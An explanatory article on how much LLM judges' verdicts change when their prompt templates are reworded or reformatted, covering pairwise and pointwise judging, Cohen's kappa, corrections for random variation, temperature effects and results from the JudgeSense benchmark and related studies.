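# How much LLM judges' verdicts change with prompt wording and formatting

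## What is in a judge's prompt template?

Developers often use one large language model (LLM), called an LLM judge, to grade the output of another. The judge receives an instruction and a piece of text, usually another model's answer, and returns a verdict, which may be a score, a label such as "safe" or "unsafe", or a choice between two answers. The prompt template is the instruction and all the other text that stays the same from one item to the next. Evaluators usually write one template and use it for the whole evaluation. If rewriting the template changes the verdicts on the same answers, then the score depends partly on the template.

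LLM judges are popular mainly because the alternatives are poor or expensive. A program can check a sum against an answer key, but it cannot mark a travel blog post that way. Older automatic metrics, which count the words an answer shares with a model text, do badly on open-ended writing. Human raters can mark such writing, but they are slow and expensive. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested whether GPT-4 could replace human raters. They gathered about 3,000 votes from 58 expert raters on answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions. On first-turn answers, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures fell to 66% and 63%.

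Judges' verdicts are used in benchmarks, safety testing and training. An MT-Bench score, which places a model on a public leaderboard, is the average of 160 grades from a judge, two for each question. In Chatbot Arena Hard, a GPT-4 judge compares each model's answers to 500 difficult prompts with fixed baseline answers (*Replacing Judges with Juries*, 2024). In safety testing, a judge receives a record of what an AI agent did and a set of written safety rules, and labels the conduct safe or unsafe. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) points out that model rankings, deployment decisions and red-teaming reports rest on those labels. For training, the survey *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) covers judges that label or filter data and judges that supply reward signals, uses in which a verdict alters the model it grades.

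MT-Bench made LLM judges standard in 2023. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) reports that before that year, fewer than 1% of papers on text generation at four major language-processing conferences used one. By 2025, 46% did, compared with 43% that used human evaluation, but only 16% of the 2025 papers checked the judge against human ratings. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) showed that prompt layout could strongly affect models answering ordinary questions. It varied only formatting, such as separators, spacing, capitalisation and the numbering of options. Across 53 tasks, the accuracy gap between the best and worst of ten random formats had a median of 7.5 points and reached 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B. The numbers do not carry over to current judges, because the models were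 small by today's standards and were not judging anything, but they gave evaluators a reason to test the judge's own prompt.

### Pairwise, pointwise and reference-based judging

In pairwise judging, the prompt contains two answers to the same question, and the judge picks the better one or, if the template allows it, declares a tie. In pointwise judging, the prompt contains one answer, and the judge gives it a score or a label. Li and colleagues write both as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where J is the judge, the Cs are the candidate answers and R is the result. Pointwise judging has n = 1 and pairwise judging has n = 2. They call judging with more than two candidates listwise.

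Zheng and colleagues describe the trade-off between comparing answers in pairs and scoring them one at a time. Scoring needs one call per answer, while the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so ten models make 45 pairs per question and a hundred make 4,950. But a direct comparison can detect differences too small to change a score, and absolute scores are more likely to drift when the evaluator replaces the judge model.

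Reference-based judging adds a known good answer to either form. A person may have written that answer, or the judge may have produced it in an earlier call, as when Zheng and colleagues graded mathematics.

### The parts of a template

The template below is an invented example. It grades a short answer pointwise, with a reference.

| Part | Text in the example |
|---|---|
| System message, containing the role | You are an impartial examiner of short answers about history. |
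| Criteria | Judge whether the answer is correct and complete. Ignore its length and style. |
| Score descriptions | 3 = correct and complete. 2 = correct, but a required point is missing. 1 = wrong. |
| Question slot | Question: {question} |
| Reference slot | Reference answer: {reference} |
| Answer slot | Answer to grade: {answer} |
| Output format | Explain your grade in one sentence. Then write a last line with only SCORE: and the number. |
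| Parser (program code that the judge never receives) | Take the last line. Accept SCORE: 1, SCORE: 2 or SCORE: 3. Record anything else as invalid. |

The words in curly braces are slots that a program fills in for each item. The system message is a separate field, placed before the user's text, that most model interfaces provide for standing instructions. The criteria and score descriptions make up the rubric. A pairwise version would have two answer slots, usually labeled A and B, and would not need score descriptions.

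Real templates often leave parts out. The default pairwise template of Zheng and colleagues assigns the model the role of an impartial judge, lists six criteria from helpfulness to level of detail, and includes a warning against favouring an answer for its position, length or assistant's name. The judge must explain itself and then put A, B or C (for a tie) in double square brackets. Their single-answer template calls for a rating from 1 to 10 but describes none of the ten scores, so the model has to work out how a 6 differs from a 7. The templates in *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), a benchmark of how judges respond to rewording, are even shorter. Each is a sentence or two long, with no role and little rubric beyond the name of a quality such as coherence.

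The parser, which is easy to overlook, is the code that turns the judge's text into the label an evaluation needs. A human reader would understand a reply that ended in "SCORE: 2/3", but the strict parser in the table would reject it. Bellibatlu and colleagues sort replies into verdicts, refusals (flagged by the model's provider) and malformed output. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to choose between passages from a medical collection, 1,000 calls produced 583 verdicts, 249 refusals and 168 malformed replies. Code that counted refusals as malformed would have reported a formatting failure rate of 41.7%. The true rate, among calls the model did not refuse, was 22.4%.

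### Model, order, decoding and temperature

The full chain from answers to verdict can be set out as

v = P(M_d(T(x, o)))

where x is the material under judgment, o the order of the options, T the template, M the model, d its decoding settings and P the parser. A change in any of the last five can change v while x stays the same.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, varied several of these together. In one experiment, ten models marked 600 answers to very hard exam questions as right or wrong, with the correct answer in the prompt. Combining the models with three levels of prompt detail and two levels of reasoning effort gave 60 judge designs. Average accuracy was 96.5%, but most of the correct labels came from near-unanimous agreement among the same judges, which favours a high figure. The designs differed much more in leniency, the share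 of a judge's errors in which it marked a wrong answer as right. Detailed prompts lowered leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed it by up to 56.1 points. A judge with 96.5% accuracy makes only about 21 errors in 600, so these large changes involve few verdicts. The choice of model was the largest source of variation in both of the paper's experiments, so a finding about a template may not hold for models it wasn't tested on.

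Temperature is the decoding setting that matters most here. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Temperature T rescales these probabilities by raising each to the power 1/T and dividing by the sum of the results. If a judge about to write its choice gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4, it will write A in about 60 of 100 calls at temperature 1 and about 69 of 100 at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0, the program always takes the most likely token, so the answer is A every time.

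Evaluators often run judges at temperature zero to make their verdicts repeatable, but this hides how close a decision was. A rewording that moved the probability of A from 0.51 to 0.49 would flip the verdict at temperature zero, while at temperature 1 it would barely change how often the judge chose A. Temperature zero also doesn't guarantee identical results. Weng and colleagues sent the same prompts three times at temperature zero to five judges, and between 0.7% and 6.8% of the paired verdicts disagreed, depending on the judge.

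Some evaluators cannot choose the temperature. One of the 25 judges in *JudgeSense* rejected any explicit temperature. The hosted service behind three of the judges in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) sets the temperature and random seed itself and does not disclose them. In a repeat run of a batch of prompts, 7 to 12 of 1,152 scores changed for each of those three judges, and none changed for a fourth, which was run at temperature zero. Most of the original replies came through an earlier form of the service call, so randomness may not explain all of the changes.

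### Edits that keep the question and edits that change it

Whether a change in verdicts is a defect depends on the purpose of the prompt edit. Some edits are meant to leave the question the same, such as using a synonym, reordering sentences or swapping answers A and B. If the judge then reaches a different decision about the same answers, that is a defect, because something irrelevant has affected the decision. Other edits add information or change the standard, such as a new criterion, a reference answer or a stricter description of the top score. A judge whose verdicts never changed after such edits would be ignoring its instructions. For example, Vaugrante and Hagendorff measured a drop in leniency with detailed prompts that added classification principles and worked examples, so some change was to be expected.

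Weng and colleagues tested both kinds of edit in one experiment on safety judges. To write equivalent versions of the rules, they restructured sentences, replaced "must not" with "is prohibited from", or moved exceptions to the front. Three annotators compared each rewrite with the original on six points: the force of the rule, its scope, its exceptions, the burden of proof, the default decision and the implied threshold. A rewrite passed only if all three found all six unchanged. The researchers also wrote a strict and a lenient version of the same rules. Going from strict to lenient flipped between 32% and 71% of verdicts, nearly all from unsafe to safe, as it should. Equivalent rewrites flipped up to 9.1% more verdicts than rerunning the identical prompt. That highest figure came from moving exceptions, which the researchers concede may change which obligation stands out to a reader, so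 unanimous agreement among annotators does not fully establish that two texts are equivalent.

Short instructions make it easier to see how rewording can change a prompt's meaning. One *JudgeSense* template for checking facts begins "Is this statement factually correct?" and another begins "Is the following statement accurate?" Both ask for YES or NO, with YES meaning the same in each. But suppose a town has 20,400 inhabitants and the statement gives 20,000. A careful person might accept the round number as factually correct but hesitate to call it accurate. A judge that answered YES to one wording and NO to the other would be drawing a distinction that the words allow. Bellibatlu and colleagues state that equal meaning is an assumption. Their automatic audit confirms that paired templates share the same permitted answers and the same direction, and they print all twenty templates, but no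 independent rater scored the pairs for equivalence. Some of the disagreement they report under rewording could therefore come from a real difference in meaning.

An earlier version of the same benchmark contained a much cruder mistake. One template asked whether a response contained factual errors, so NO meant that the response was accurate. A judge that answered both wordings correctly therefore gave opposite labels and was counted as inconsistent. The apparent flip rate was almost identical for every judge, which suggested that the template was the cause. The authors withdrew that version, which also had other faults.

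### Cohen's kappa

The simplest way to compare verdicts under two templates is to count how often they match. Raw agreement flatters a judge that gives one label most of the time, since two lists made up mostly of "pass" will match often whatever the judge is doing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each label occurs in each list. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

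Suppose a judge grades 100 answers under two templates and changes its verdict on 12 of them, six from pass to fail and six from fail to pass. In the first column below, it passes 90 answers under each template, and in the second it passes 50.

| | 90 passes per template | 50 passes per template |
|---|---|---|
| Pass under both | 84 | 44 |
| Fail under both | 4 | 44 |
| Different verdicts | 12 | 12 |
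| Observed agreement | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Chance agreement | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 |
| Kappa | 0.06 / 0.18 = 0.33 | 0.38 / 0.50 = 0.76 |

Raw agreement between the two templates is 88% in both columns. In the first column, though, only 4 of the 16 answers that failed under either template failed under both, so kappa is lower there.

The same correction puts the MT-Bench results in proportion. Random guessing would produce 50% agreement without ties and 33% with them, so the 85% and 66% between GPT-4 and the experts become about 0.70 and 0.49. (These are not strictly Cohen's kappa, which takes its chance level from the labels that the raters actually gave.)

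Plain kappa treats a change from 4 to 5 as just as serious as a change from 1 to 5. For scores on a scale, quadratically weighted kappa penalises each disagreement by the square of its distance, so on a five-point scale a one-point difference gets a sixteenth of the maximum penalty. Bellibatlu and colleagues use this weighted form for their coherence ratings. A judge can score well on it while often failing to repeat the exact number.

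## How is the effect of wording separated from random variation?

When an evaluator rewords a template and the verdict changes, the new wording may have caused the change, or the judge may have sampled a different label by chance. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem with two imaginary judges that each choose answer A half the time. One picks at random between A and B whatever the template. The other always gives the same verdict for a given template, choosing A for half the templates and B for the rest.

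An evaluator who sends two randomly chosen templates, once each, will see the verdict change half the time with either judge. The judges differ only when the evaluator sends the same template again. To measure the difference, write P_x for the list of verdict probabilities under template x, p̄ for the average of those lists over all templates, and ‖·‖² for the sum of the squared entries of a list. Then

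U_prompt = average over templates of ‖P_x − p̄‖²

U_within = average over templates of (1 − ‖P_x‖²)

U_prompt measures how much the verdict probabilities vary between templates. ‖P_x‖² is the chance that two calls with template x return the same verdict, so U_within is the chance that the two verdicts differ.

| | Random under every template | Fixed by the template |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of A and B | (½, ½) under every template | (1, 0) under half, (0, 1) under half |
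| Average over templates | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |
| U_prompt | 0 | (½)² + (½)² = ½ |
| U_within | 1 − (¼ + ¼) = ½ | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Sum | ½ | ½ |

Random variation and sensitivity to wording require different tests. Repeated calls with one template will show that a judge choosing at random between two answers is evenly split. A judge whose verdict depends only on the wording will return the same verdict on every such call, so a second template is needed to detect the dependence.

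### The JudgeSense score and its correction

The *JudgeSense* benchmark's Judge Sensitivity Score is the share of items on which a judge returns the same label under two paraphrased templates. A score of 0.8 means the verdict differed on one item in five. The score doesn't measure correctness, so a judge that makes the same mistakes under both wordings gets a 1.

To allow for randomness, Bellibatlu and colleagues send each item to the judge four times: template A, template A again, template B, and template B again. Repeat agreement is the share of items on which identical prompts produce the same verdict. The corrected score is

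ΔJSS = paraphrase agreement − repeat agreement

and it is negative when rewording costs more agreement than repetition does. This extra loss is the wording effect.

Suppose that on one item the judge chooses A with probability 0.9 under the first template and 0.7 under the second.

- Two calls with different templates agree with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66.
- Two calls with the first template agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.
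- Two calls with the second template agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58.
- Repeat agreement, averaged over both templates, is 0.70.

The corrected score is therefore 0.66 − 0.70 = −0.04. The same number comes from the differences between the two sets of probabilities: −½ × (0.2² + 0.2²) = −0.04. This holds in general. If p_k and q_k are the probabilities of label k under the two templates, the expected corrected score is

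−½ Σ (p_k − q_k)²

A sum of squares cannot be negative, so the expected score cannot be positive. But a score estimated from a limited number of calls can come out above zero, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's did on one of the four tasks (+0.019).

The usual significance test is nearly worthless here because it only tests whether the effect is exactly zero. That would require two different texts to give identical probabilities on every item, which is almost certainly false, so a large enough sample will reject it for almost any judge. Bellibatlu and colleagues make this point about their own results and rely instead on a test of whether the loss exceeds 0.02, which two of their four tasks pass. They chose that threshold after the first judge's results were in.

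Squaring also makes moderate effects look small. With two labels, the loss equals the square of the change in the probability of A. In the example, rewording changed that probability by 20 percentage points but the score by only 4.

### Why an erratic judge can look stable

Suppose a rewording lowers the probability that the judge chooses A from 0.6 to 0.4, so the judge now favours B. Paraphrase agreement is 0.48 and repeat agreement is 0.52, so the loss is only 0.04. At temperature zero, the same judge would always choose A under one template and always B under the other, and the loss would be 1. With two labels and a repeat agreement of r, the identity above limits the loss to 2r − 1. The loss is therefore at most 0.80 when repeat agreement is 0.90, and at most 0.04 when it is 0.52.

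Bellibatlu and colleagues came across this when they ran Claude Haiku 4.5 on the same items and templates in two ways. They called the model directly, and they also ran it through an agent harness, software that wraps a model so it can carry out tasks. The harness sent the items in batches of fifty and gave no control over temperature.

| Coherence ratings by Claude Haiku 4.5 | Direct call | Agent harness |
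|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase agreement | 0.792 | 0.560 |
| Repeat agreement | 0.998 | 0.684 |
| Corrected score | −0.206 | −0.124 |

When the judge was run through the harness, its verdicts matched less often under rewording, but its corrected score was closer to zero. The measured loss shrank by 40% to 86% across the four tasks. The test covered only one model and one harness, so the size of the drop may not carry over to other set-ups. An evaluator who plans to run a judge inside a harness should measure the loss there.

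The benchmark excludes from its conclusions the 11 of 98 combinations of judge and task with repeat agreement below 0.90. The researchers introduced this cut-off after a pilot in which a wrongly set decoding parameter lowered repeat agreement to 0.864 and the wording effect disappeared. The cut-off isn't neutral, because repeat agreement is part of the score it filters. Without it, the largest of the four average losses would fall from 0.181 to 0.158 and the smallest would rise from 0.034 to 0.039. Neither change is large enough to alter the overall findings.

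### Splitting disagreement into four parts

In pairwise judging, the order of the two answers also causes disagreement. Feng and colleagues therefore combine every template with both orders and run the judge several times on each combination. They convert each letter the judge picks back to the answer it stood for, so choosing the same answer in either position counts as the same verdict. They keep ties and invalid outputs as separate categories.

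For K templates and two orders, let P_ko be the verdict probabilities under template k and order o. P_k is the average of P_ko over both orders, P_o is the average over all templates, and p̄ is the overall average.

| Component | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | (1/K) Σ ‖P_k − p̄‖² | Verdicts depend on the template, after averaging over both orders |
| Order | ½ Σ ‖P_o − p̄‖² | Verdicts depend on which answer comes first, after averaging over templates |
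| Interaction | (1/2K) Σ ‖P_ko − P_k − P_o + p̄‖² | The effect of order differs from template to template |
| Call | (1/2K) Σ (1 − ‖P_ko‖²) | Two calls with the same template and order disagree |

The four components add up to 1 − ‖p̄‖², the chance that two calls disagree when the evaluator picks the template and order at random each time.

If an evaluator computes JudgeSense's corrected loss for every pair of templates, once in each answer order, and averages the results, the average is K/(K − 1) times the sum of the prompt and interaction components. A test that keeps the answers in one order therefore cannot separate a template's general effect from its effect on position bias. In the example with probabilities 0.9 and 0.7, the prompt component is 0.02 if order makes no difference. With two templates, K/(K − 1) is 2, which gives the loss of 0.04 found earlier.

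The main source of disagreement varies by judge. Feng and colleagues ran four models at temperature 1 on 50 pairs of answers, using six templates that differed only in headings and delimiters. Random variation between repeated calls made up 76% of all disagreement for Qwen3.6-27B and 89% for GPT-OSS-120B. For Gemma-3-27B and Claude Haiku 4.5, the largest component was the order of the answers. The component due to prompt template was below 0.02 for all four models.

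### Why a few repeats are not enough

A judge's probabilities have to be estimated from the shares of its verdicts in a sample. Putting those shares directly into the formula overestimates the prompt component, because two templates with identical probabilities will usually produce different shares in a small sample. Similarly, two fair coins flipped ten times each will usually show different numbers of heads.

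The size of the error follows in three steps. With R calls on one combination of template and order, the observed shares scatter around the true probabilities with an average squared error of (1 − ‖P_ko‖²)/R, or U_call/R once averaged over all combinations. Averaging a template's two orders halves this to U_call/2R. Measuring distances from the average of K templates, which contains the same errors, removes a fraction 1/K. The expected excess is therefore

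(K − 1) U_call / 2KR

For the random judge from the start of this section, U_call is ½ and the true prompt component is zero. But with six templates and two calls per combination, the naive estimate would average about 0.10.

Feng and colleagues remove the excess by comparing only distinct calls. Squaring the observed shares also compares each call with itself, which always counts as agreement. If two calls return A and B, the observed shares are (½, ½) and their squares sum to ½, but the two calls disagree, so the result should be 0. If both return the same verdict, either method gives 1. For an evenly split judge these two cases are equally likely, so squaring the shares gives 0.75 on average, while comparing distinct calls gives 0.5, the true chance of agreement. The corrected estimator uses distinct pairs within each combination and ordinary products between combinations. In this balanced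 design it is equivalent to a classical analysis-of-variance correction. It needs at least two calls per combination, and it can return a negative number when the true component is near zero.

To test the correction, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B six byte-identical templates, so the true prompt component was zero. With two calls per combination, the naive estimate was 0.0406 and the corrected one was −0.0053. In another test on the same 50 items, they used six distinct templates and compared estimates from two calls with a separate reference run of 16 calls. The correction reduced the average error per item from 0.0365 to 0.0160.

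When the researchers split the reference run's 16 calls into two sets of eight, the prompt components of individual items correlated at only 0.15 to 0.20 between the sets. Eight calls per combination can support an average over many items, but they provide little information about which items are sensitive to wording, at least for a judge this random.

In *Brittlebench*, which measures how models respond to altered test questions, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) derive a similar split into item difficulty, prompt sensitivity and variation between runs. But they ran each altered question only once, so they cannot separate prompt sensitivity from variation between runs, and they describe their prompt component as an upper bound.

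*AgentJudgeBench* (2026), a benchmark for judges of AI agents' tool calls, estimates random variation from a temperature experiment. One judge's alignment score varied by at most 0.6 points across three temperatures on 3,771 records, while changing the prompt format moved the score by more than 5 points in one pairing of judge and generator. This is good evidence that the format changed the average, but it doesn't show how many individual verdicts changed, because flips in opposite directions cancel out in an average.

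Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, repeated every call 20 times. Two judges compared answers to ten questions under two prompts, and the majority preference changed between prompts in 5 of the 20 judge–question pairs. Even with 20 calls, chance could explain some of these changes, because a judge evenly split under both prompts would change its majority about a third of the time, not counting 10–10 ties as changes. One prompt also added step-by-step instructions, so the prompts differed in more than phrasing.

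Feng and colleagues show that the smallest prompt component a test can detect is proportional to 1/(R√(NK)), where R is the number of repeats, N the number of items and K the number of templates. Doubling the repeats therefore helps as much as using four times as many items or templates. This holds for detecting an effect on the items tested. An evaluator who wants the result to hold for new items needs to test more items, because differences between items account for most of the remaining uncertainty.

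### Lowering the temperature

Feng and colleagues tested how setting the temperature to zero, an apparently easy way to remove random variation, affects the prompt component. They used 40 pairs of answers, half from LLMBar, which tests how well judges assess instruction-following, and half from JudgeBench, which tests how well they assess correctness. Qwen3.6-27B judged each pair in both orders under 48 paraphrased templates, with four calls per combination, at temperatures of 1, 0.2 and 0.

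With K = 48 and R = 4, the expected excess in the naive estimate is 47/384, or about 0.122, times the call component.

| Qwen3.6-27B | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.2 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call component | 0.3539 | 0.0825 | 0.0057 |
| Naive prompt estimate | 0.0546 | 0.0434 | 0.0546 |
| Excess (0.122 × call component) | 0.0433 | 0.0101 | 0.0007 |
| Corrected prompt component | 0.0113 | 0.0333 | 0.0539 |
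| Order component | 0.0552 | 0.1469 | 0.1777 |
| Interaction component | 0.0102 | 0.0364 | 0.0523 |
| Total disagreement | 0.4305 | 0.2990 | 0.2896 |

The naive estimate of the prompt component was the same at temperature 1 and temperature 0, but the corrected estimate was almost five times as large at temperature 0. About four-fifths of the naive estimate was sampling noise at temperature 1, while nearly all of it was a real effect of the template at temperature 0. The two naive estimates matched exactly by coincidence in this design and would have differed with another number of repeats.

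Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced total disagreement between verdicts, but a much larger share of what remained was systematic. Agreement between verdicts under different templates, a common measure, rose from 0.57 to 0.71, which an evaluator could easily misread as lower sensitivity to wording. The rise does mean that a single call per item is less likely to be contradicted by a single call under another template. Averaging repeated calls removes most of the variation at temperature 1, but at temperature 0 the repeats are nearly all identical, so averaging them leaves the template's influence in place.

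A simple model explains the rise. Suppose that, at temperature 1, a judge's log-odds of choosing A over B are a under one template and −a under another. Lowering the temperature to T divides the log-odds by T, so the probability of A becomes

σ(±a/T), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

is the logistic function. If order has no effect, the two components are

U_prompt = ½ tanh²(a/2T)

U_call = 1 / (2 cosh²(a/2T))

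and their sum is ½ at every temperature. For a = 0.4, a slight preference, the numbers are as follows.

| Temperature | Probability of A under each template | Prompt component | Call component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| 0.2 | 0.88 and 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Approaching 0 | 1 and 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

At temperature 1, this judge is close to the random judge described at the start, and near temperature 0 it becomes the judge whose template determines the verdict.

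If the judge favors the same answer under both templates, however, the difference between them disappears as the temperature approaches 0. For example, log-odds of 0.4 and 0.8 give probabilities of A of 0.60 and 0.69 at temperature 1, and both approach 1 as the temperature falls. Lowering the temperature should therefore raise the prompt component on some items and lower it on others, as it did for Qwen, where the estimate rose on 177 of 240 items and fell on 55.

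Gemma4-31B-IT showed a smaller rise on the same 40 pairs, from 0.019 to 0.033. Its call component was only 0.045 at temperature 1, so there was little randomness to convert by lowering the temperature.

The first experiment left some doubt about the size of the effect because the most conservative intervals for the rise included zero for both models. Feng and colleagues then ran several replications, fixing the success criteria in advance.

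| Replication | Rise in Qwen's prompt component | Rise in Gemma's prompt component |
|---|---|---|
| New calls, same items and templates | 0.045 | 0.012 |
| 120 new items from LLMBar and JudgeBench | 0.042 | 0.011 |
| 80 new items from RewardBench 2 | 0.026 | 0.011 |
| 120 new items from all three benchmarks | 0.031 | 0.007 |
| 24 new templates, original items | 0.039 | 0.011 |

The 95% interval excluded zero in every case. The rise also appeared among 12 templates that contained the same five sentences in different orders, so a difference in meaning is unlikely to explain it. For the full set of templates, the evidence that the meaning stayed the same comes from automated checks, with no human review. Both judges are open-weight models of about 30 billion parameters that answered without reasoning first, so the experiment doesn't establish how large the effect is in bigger models or in models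 that do reason first.

Reasoning can add random variation. When Feng and colleagues gave Gemma4-31B-IT up to 1,024 tokens to think before judging 80 pairs, its call component rose from 0.023 to 0.077. An evaluator who turns on reasoning therefore needs to remeasure repeat agreement before comparing templates.

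## How often does rewording the instruction change the verdict?

Rewording the instruction changes only a few verdicts when a judge chooses between two labels, and many more when it rates on a scale. Bellibatlu and colleagues measured this with the corrected score from the previous section. Paraphrasing the instruction lowered agreement by 3 to 6 percentage points on three two-label tasks and by 18 points on a task with a five-point scale. Effects were much larger in some other experiments, but most of those changed more than the wording.

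### JudgeSense: four tasks and 25 judges

*JudgeSense* contains 880 items from datasets that already had human labels. Judges decide whether a statement is factually correct (250 items), rate the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5 (250), pick the more relevant of two medical passages (250), and pick the better of two MT-Bench answers (130). In the two pairwise tasks, each pair appears in both orders, so a judge that always answered A would be right exactly half the time.

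Each task has five templates, and every item comes with one of the ten possible pairs. The 25 judges come from eight vendors and include Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. All but one ran at temperature zero. The benchmark counts a malformed reply as a disagreement and leaves out calls the provider refused.

The table covers only judges with repeat agreement of at least 0.90 on the task.

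| Task | Judges | Average corrected score | Range across judges | Standard error | Loss above 0.02? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 19 | −0.181 | −0.332 to −0.062 | 0.026 | Yes |
| Factuality | 24 | −0.057 | −0.140 to −0.012 | 0.012 | Yes |
| Preference | 20 | −0.045 | −0.131 to 0.000 | 0.012 | Not established |
| Relevance | 24 | −0.034 | −0.114 to +0.008 | 0.010 | Not established |

Before the correction for repeat agreement, the median judge gave a different coherence rating under the second wording on 24% of summaries. It gave a different factuality verdict on about 10% of statements.

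Seven of the 25 judges are Qwen models from Alibaba. Models from one vendor share training data and methods, so treating them as independent would count a shared sensitivity seven times. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore clustered the standard errors by vendor, which made them about 1.4 to 1.6 times as large. All four losses would be significantly larger than the 0.02 threshold without clustering, but only the losses for coherence and factuality remain so with it. Preference narrowly misses significance, with a p-value of 0.042 before correction for testing four tasks and about 0.083 after. Relevance has a p-value of 0.106 even before correction.

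The effects on preference and relevance may still matter in practice. On each of these tasks, 13 judges had a measured effect too small for their sample to detect reliably.

### Why coherence ratings change most

A judge choosing among five ratings can change its verdict in more ways than a judge choosing between two. To find out how much this mattered, Bellibatlu and colleagues merged ratings of 4 and 5 into "high" and ratings of 1 to 3 into "low", then recalculated the score. Changes within a group, such as from 4 to 5, no longer counted, and the average loss fell by 59%, from 0.181 to 0.074. The loss had been three times the loss on factuality and was now about 1.3 times. The size of the reduction depends on the cutoff, because a cutoff between 2 and 3 would have counted different changes.

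Most changed ratings probably moved by one point. The median judge gave the same rating under both wordings on 76% of summaries, while the median weighted kappa, which penalises small differences lightly, was 0.82. Gemma-4-31B gave the same rating on 84.8% of summaries and had a weighted kappa of 0.941. If all its changes had been by one point, the standard deviation of its ratings would be about 1.1, which is ordinary for a five-point scale. If all had been by two points, the standard deviation would have to be about 2.3, but it cannot exceed 2 for ratings from 1 to 5.

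The templates may explain this, because all five describe only the ends of the scale, with 1 as incoherent and 5 as very coherent, and none defines the line between a 3 and a 4. A rewording could shift that line slightly and change the scores of summaries near it by one point. The task is also hard for these judges. The most accurate one matched the human label on 45.2% of summaries, while a judge that always answered 4 would have matched it on 34.8%.

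The small losses on two-label tasks may understate how sensitive judges are to rewording. If a rewording lowers a judge's probability of YES from 0.95 to 0.60, the verdict at temperature zero is still YES. On a five-point scale, a similar drop in confidence could turn a 5 into a 4.

A judge can also do well on a paraphrase test because the instruction has little influence on it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a paper on rubrics rather than the 2023 MT-Bench study, reversed the meaning of the criteria for 1,000 medical conversations and left the answers unchanged. Every verdict should have flipped, but only 16.8% did for answers from Gemma and 32.2% for answers from LLaMA. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria, and the researchers checked them by hand. Faulty reversals could explain part of the shortfall, though probably not most of it.

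### Limits of JudgeSense and its withdrawn first version

*JudgeSense* has no OpenAI judges. The researchers had planned to use the GPT models through a subscription harness, but left them out because the harness doesn't show its decoding settings. They also dropped three flagship models because of cost, and most of the judges are small or mid-sized models.

Each task has only five templates, so the results apply more to those particular wordings than to paraphrases in general. Each item has only one pair of templates, so any difference between two templates could come from the items they were used with, and the data cannot show which template is the most stable. All the prompts are in English.

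The lack of an independent check on meaning matters most for the smaller effects, where a few real differences in meaning could account for much of the loss. The templates also differ in layout, with the query almost halfway through one relevance template and near the start of another.

The first version of the benchmark, which Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew after review, had other faults besides the inverted template described in the first section. Its 75 items were hardcoded in the program, although the paper listed existing benchmarks as their source. The correct answer came first in every pairwise item, so a judge that always chose A looked perfect, and most judges had a consistency score of 1.000.

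The first version of *JudgeSense* claimed that the task matters more than the choice of judge, based on three judges from one vendor. The current version, with 880 items and 25 judges, finds that the two matter about equally, and the researchers have retracted the earlier claim. Online summaries often describe the withdrawn version, whose figures should not be used as results.

### Tests that found larger effects

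In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-4o and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, on 12 datasets at near-zero temperature. For each type of judge, they used the original prompt and four paraphrases written by Claude 3 Opus. They treated each prompt as a rater and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters.

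When they sent the same prompt five times, kappa was 0.89. Across the five wordings, it averaged 0.40 in their table of results, although their text puts it at 0.24. The averages varied by task:

| Task | Labels | Kappa across five wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Does the answer follow from the source? | 1–5 | 0.69 |
| Is the answer correct, given a known answer? | 1–5 | 0.47 |
| General quality of a response | 1–10 | 0.28 |
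| Four qualities of a dialogue, such as "interesting" | Yes or no | 0.26 to 0.39 |

These values are far lower than those in *JudgeSense*, and the choice of measure explains only part of the gap. The median *JudgeSense* judge gave the same verdict on about 90% of factuality items when the instruction was reworded. If the labels are evenly split, that corresponds to a kappa of about 0.81, which is still far above the values for the yes-or-no questions about dialogue.

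One likely reason is that the paraphrases were looser. One prompt asks whether a response is understandable, and its paraphrase asks whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". A careful reader might answer yes to the first question and no to the second for a dense technical explanation. Human raters scored the prompt pairs on whether both prompts asked for the same task, and the average was 76 out of 100. The prompts also differed in how they framed the judge's role and specified the output. The fall in kappa is therefore good evidence about the effect of swapping one plausible prompt for another, but weaker evidence about the effect of phrasing alone.

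An automatic similarity score would not have identified the paraphrases that changed verdicts least. The prompt pairs scored between 0.92 and 0.95 on a standard measure of similarity in meaning, but agreement between their verdicts ranged from a kappa of 0 to 0.7. The correlation between similarity and agreement was −0.11.

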